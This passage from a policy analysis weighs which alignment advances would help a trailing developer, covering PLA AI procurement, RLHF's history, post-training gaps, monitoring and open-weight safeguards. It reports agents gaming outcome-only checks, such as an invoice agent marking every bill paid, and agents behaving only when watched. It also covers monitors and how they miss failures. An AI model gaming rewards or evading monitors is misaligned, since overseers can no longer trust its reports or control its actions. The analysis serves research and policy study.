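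Only some of these problems are alignment problems. A drone that attacks its own side because it learned the wrong goal in training has an alignment problem, but one that does so because the enemy has jammed its sensors mostly doesn't. Better alignment would do little to help an army with poor data and unreliable communications.

The study also can't show how much these doubts affect decisions. Journal authors don't choose what the PLA fields, and an engineer who writes that testing is weak may be hoping for a larger testing budget. The articles also predate the rise of Chinese chatbots, so they cover systems such as image recognition and autonomous vehicles, not how a general-purpose agent might behave on a commander's computer. CSET had earlier read 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 in the same way, rightly arguing that high-level plans are poor indicators of what a country develops. Published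 articles are somewhat better evidence than plans, but they are still indirect.

### What the PLA buys

Purchases are better evidence of intentions. A later CSET study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024, after the doubting articles had appeared. Traditional defence companies won the most work, but private companies took part too. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Cole McFaul, a co-author of the study, who said the "sheer ambition" of the programme surprised him. The PLA is developing swarms of drones that can find, track and attack targets together. It has also asked suppliers for robot dogs, humanoid robots and software to help commanders make decisions faster.

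DeepSeek's models spread quickly through this market in 2025. In February the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. In March the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command said it was using DeepSeek's R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. In October Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. A US official had earlier claimed more than 150 mentions, but his count included affiliated organisations, and Reuters could not verify it.

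A military laboratory can easily run DeepSeek's published weights on a closed network without asking DeepSeek. DeepSeek's new conditions for publishing weights might slow such users in future, but an army can ask a Chinese company for a model privately.

A notice or a trade-show vehicle doesn't prove that troops use the system. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick points to other obstacles, including dependence on foreign chips and doubts about whether the PLA has enough technically skilled staff. He also thinks the PLA's centralised command may stop it from making full use of AI decision aids. An officer who must wait for orders gains little from software that recommends an action in seconds.

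Distrust of people, however, may make China's leaders more willing to use AI. They are not confident in the PLA's chain of command, which is one reason for their interest in decision-support software. A leader who doubts his officers might accept a somewhat unreliable model if he thinks relying on them is worse. The military would then tolerate more risk, even if journal writers were still uneasy.

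### Do the doubts delay anything?

The clearest limit China has publicly accepted concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This limit is about who has authority, so a better alignment method would be unlikely to change it soon.

For other uses, there is no known case of the PLA holding back a working system because commanders didn't trust it. Secrecy would hide most such cases, so their absence proves little. But the PLA kept buying AI widely after its own experts had described the dangers, and it began trying out DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, while outside researchers were showing how easily attackers could manipulate the model. The doubts don't seem to have delayed this early adoption.

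Concerns about reliability may have influenced which tasks AI was given first. A person can catch mistakes when AI suggests treatments to a doctor or drives a supply vehicle, but often can't when it chooses targets for a swarm on a jammed battlefield. If unreliability is delaying anything in the PLA, it is probably weapons that act without a person checking them. The military might also field a targeting aid early and have an officer approve each target. An alignment advance would not change when that aid was deployed, but it could persuade commanders to let the officer check fewer targets.

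## Which alignment advances would speed up a trailing developer?

Some alignment research makes a model easier to sell, while other work mainly helps a developer learn how dangerous its model is. One advance could save a trailing developer months and another could save it no time at all, so a government considering sharing its research would have to judge each kind separately.

### Teaching models to follow instructions

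A model trained only on raw text predicts what comes next. If someone asks it how to chase an unpaid invoice, it might add three more questions, as if it were continuing a forum post. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn such a model into an assistant, began as alignment research. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimates that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

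*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 further, using the second model's predictions as the reward for its answers. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests respectively, a tiny amount compared with the text a model learns from in its initial training.

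The contractors preferred the retrained GPT-3 to the original 85% of the time. When an answer was supposed to use only information in the request, the retrained models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training.

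"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" found that contractors preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than GPT-3. This matters to a developer short of chips because a smaller model needs far less computing power to run, so a company that can please customers with one can serve many more of them on the same chips.

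That gain was a one-off. Leading Chinese developers already use feedback training or something like it, so they would be applying an improved version to models that follow most ordinary instructions.

### Did feedback training speed up the field?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used this method. Some people who worry about AI safety then concluded that alignment researchers had helped start a commercial race. Christiano defended the research soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online post that drew a long argument in the comments.

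His main critic there argued that feedback training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Anthropic was the only other leading lab that had built its own version, and it employed many of the same people, so the critic doubted that others would have done so soon. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of that to feedback training.

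Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as feedback training. OpenAI had sold one model tuned only on examples and a later one tuned with feedback, and the comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it, the model underneath was much stronger than GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how good such models had become. He thought people would have found out by the time GPT-4 arrived. He also expected that somebody would eventually have adopted feedback training.

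Christiano's and the critic's estimates were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought ChatGPT had attracted money aimed directly at advanced AI and had started a race between Google and Microsoft. If feedback training accounted for half of that effect, his estimate implies that the method itself sped up very powerful AI by four to eight weeks.

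In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, sent users hostile messages. The critic took this as proof that a chatbot without feedback training wasn't commercially viable, but the claim that Microsoft had skipped feedback training was an outsider's guess. Another participant added that two models with similar average scores can behave very differently when users try to provoke them, which weakens Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models.

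Both men were estimating the effect on the whole field. A rival's gain depends on how quickly it adopts the method. OpenAI published its results in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and few competitors did much with them until they saw that people wanted the product. An alignment advance might therefore help a trailing developer less when the leader shares it than when the leader's customers become enthusiastic about it, and by then the rival would be trying to copy it anyway.

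### Are Chinese products worse than their models?

The Strange Loop Canon blog essay *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* claims that Western companies are much better at making models pleasant to use, especially through post-training. It describes the products of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as "differentially worse" than the models behind them. If that is right, unsolved alignment problems already slow Chinese developers by making their products worse, even if none of them fears a disaster. The essay gives no data, but some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 bear on the claim.

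| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 scores about as well as Opus 4.6 on exam questions but falls well behind on PortBench, a longer task that its developer couldn't have trained for. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has nearly the same pattern of scores. The simpler explanation is that both are weaker models and the public tests are too easy to show it, rather than that DeepSeek V4 knows a lot but is poor at practical work.

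The comparison still gives the essay's claim some support. OpenAI reached V4's level with a model it sells as the small, cheap member of its family, so it may get better performance from a model of a given size. Better post-training could explain that, but so could distillation from OpenAI's larger models.

Evidence on factual errors is older. The University of Hong Kong tested 2025 models for inventing facts and for straying from the user's instructions or text. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models but trailed the GPT-5 and Claude series, and DeepSeek's models were weaker. Models were generally good at following instructions and worse at getting facts right. This is some evidence against the claim that unsolved alignment problems hold back a trailing developer, because feedback training most directly teaches models to follow instructions. A model may also get facts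 wrong because it knows less.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience index is better suited to separating ignorance from unreliability. It adds points for correct answers, deducts them for invented ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. If a Chinese model matched an American one on general ability but did much worse on this index, that would be good evidence of weaker post-training.

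### Why post-training might be weaker in China

Post-training has become far more important since GPT-3. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built its flagship models from o1 to GPT-5 on the same base model, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

Kourabi and Patel thought that most Chinese developers were still at an early stage in January 2026. They estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for initial training. But Google probably used an even smaller share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a strong model, so a low share doesn't prove that a model is poor.

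Data may be a bigger problem. According to notes on the researcher Nathan Lambert's visit to Chinese labs in May 2026 (bayesiansapien, 2026), the outside data industry there is "relatively poor quality", so researchers spend much of their time building practice environments themselves. Kourabi and Patel believe that Moonshot and Z.ai also buy from Surge, an American supplier, and that these purchases did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

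Chinese companies may also get fewer chances to correct their mistakes. A former ByteDance engineer estimated that Google can complete a full round of training in three months while ByteDance needs about six, according to Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*. He blamed the gap on chips, infrastructure and poor data.

None of these people said that Chinese developers lacked a method. If they are right, a shared alignment method would close only part of the gap, because a company would still need good practice tasks and enough chips to use it. However, according to a guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips for the initial training of large models but do use them for post-training. If so, export controls would limit post-training less, and a Chinese company could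 more easily use an advance in post-training.

The quality gap doesn't seem to stop customers from using Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb used Qwen for customer service and that Coinbase halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM models. A million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. DoorDash gives Kimi "lower-level work" in coding, which suggests some companies keep harder tasks for more expensive models. A more reliable agent would help a Chinese developer most on those harder tasks.

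*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face by March. A more reliable model might speed up that loop, although a company doesn't see what goes wrong when customers run the weights on their own machines.

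The essay's claim is plausible, but a general lag in data, chips and ability would explain the evidence about as well as a specific weakness in alignment. Nobody has measured how many months of delay poor post-training causes.

### Keeping agents honest and within their permissions

Agents learn in practice environments, such as a copy of a website or an office program, where an automatic check determines whether they completed a task. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000. If the check covers only the result, an agent gets the same reward for taking a shortcut as for doing the task properly. That is how the invoice agent learned to mark every bill as paid.

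One remedy is to check the agent's conduct as well. The software already records each action, so a developer can withhold the reward when an agent opens a file it had no permission to use or gives a false account of its work. But the developer must know in advance what counts as overstepping, and an agent may learn to behave only when it detects a check. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults show that even a leading company hasn't solved the problem.

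A trailing developer could adopt a working solution quickly. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, and adding a better check to such tasks should be much cheaper than creating new ones. The resulting agents would be easier to sell, whether or not the company had feared them. Any developer, ministry or commander waiting for a trustworthy agent could also start using one.

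This kind of alignment work would probably speed up a rival more than any other. It would also do the most to prevent loss of control, so refusing to share it would leave the rival's agents with the faults that other countries have most reason to fear.

### Reading a model's inner workings

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity and look for patterns that match an idea, such as an intention to deceive. If they find a reliable pattern, they can build a detector that warns them when the model's output conflicts with what its internal activity indicates.

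Customers have little reason to pay directly for a deception detector. A company that was going to release its model anyway would gain little time from one, though it might find the cause of a fault sooner. A careful developer would gain more, because a trustworthy detector could supply the evidence the developer was waiting for, such as the safety margin that DeepSeek's strictest tier requires. The danger is that the detector misses well-hidden deception and the developer is falsely reassured.

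### Testing for dangerous behaviour

Testing can bring a model's release forward if a regulator is waiting for results, or delay it if the tests reveal a fault, but it does not change the model itself.

Testing models can still help a rival in less obvious ways. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers find ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these also work for ordinary users. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results so much that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A precise measure of a dangerous skill would also give someone trying to develop that skill in a model a score to aim for.

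These problems mostly concern tests of what a model can do. A test of whether an agent accepts shutdown or tells the truth about its work gives away much less, and a developer trying to improve its score would be working on alignment, provided it didn't merely train the model to pass. Chinese companies could already run many such tests within a week, so a foreign test would save them little time.

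### Monitoring models in use

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches what an agent does and can alert staff or stop the agent. It lets a developer use a model it doesn't fully trust, as OpenAI does. A better monitor could let a Chinese company use a new model on its own code earlier, or sell access to an agent it would otherwise withhold.

The benefit of monitoring disappears when the developer publishes the weights, because users then decide whether to run a monitor. It also shrinks if the monitor needs a lot of compute, which a company short of chips would have to take from its customers. Monitoring makes a given system safer but may lead a developer to use a system it should have kept switched off. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate on testing monitors with less risk than on testing the models themselves.

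### Making open weights hard to misuse

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba did with material on hacking. Researchers also try to train models so that later attempts to teach them harmful skills fail or become very expensive.

Better protection against misuse would have almost no commercial value, and it may remove skills that some customers want for defence. It would make published models safer but would seldom speed up their release, because few Chinese developers have withheld weights for fear of misuse. An American government worried about both misuse and the speed of Chinese development should therefore be able to share this kind of advance more easily than most.

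### How this compares with Bucknall and colleagues' ranking

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation for four risks: advancing AI abilities everywhere, helping a rival in particular, exposing secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do harm. Based on these risks, they favour verification and shared protocols over shared infrastructure and model testing.

Some advances, such as tools for verifying how much compute a training run used, don't make anyone's model better. A partner might hide a backdoor in these tools to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying people to find flaws. Shared infrastructure is more likely to help a rival because its researchers could use the computers for other purposes, although it would be hard for them to make a large advance unnoticed on computers both sides run.

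Ranking the areas only by how much they would speed up a trailing developer gives a different order. Testing is one of their riskier areas, largely because it involves secrets and techniques for raising performance, but it would seldom bring a deployment forward. Training agents to be reliable is the work most likely to do that, and it isn't among their four areas. A government that follows their ranking will avoid most of the speed-up, but it will also leave out the research that could help most with loss of control.

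| Technique | Constraint it eases | Likely effect on a trailing developer's speed | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Product quality, and chips for serving customers | Large in 2022, smaller now | Fewer ordinary mistakes, little protection against misuse |
| Honest agents that respect permissions | Product quality, and fear of loss of control | Probably the largest | Large, unless developers respond by releasing riskier agents |
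| Reading a model's inner workings | Doubt about whether a model is safe | Small, except for a careful developer | Large if the readings are reliable, harmful if they reassure falsely |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | Missing evidence for a regulator or safety committee | Small, and sometimes a delay | Good if the developer acts on the results |
| Monitoring | Distrust of a model that the developer runs itself | Moderate for internal use and paid access, none for open weights | Moderate, because some failures escape notice |
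| Protecting open weights | Fear of misuse | Very small, because most Chinese developers publish anyway | Large against misuse if the protection survives retraining |
| Verification and shared protocols | Distrust between countries, and missing standards | Very small | Indirect, through agreements that both sides can check |
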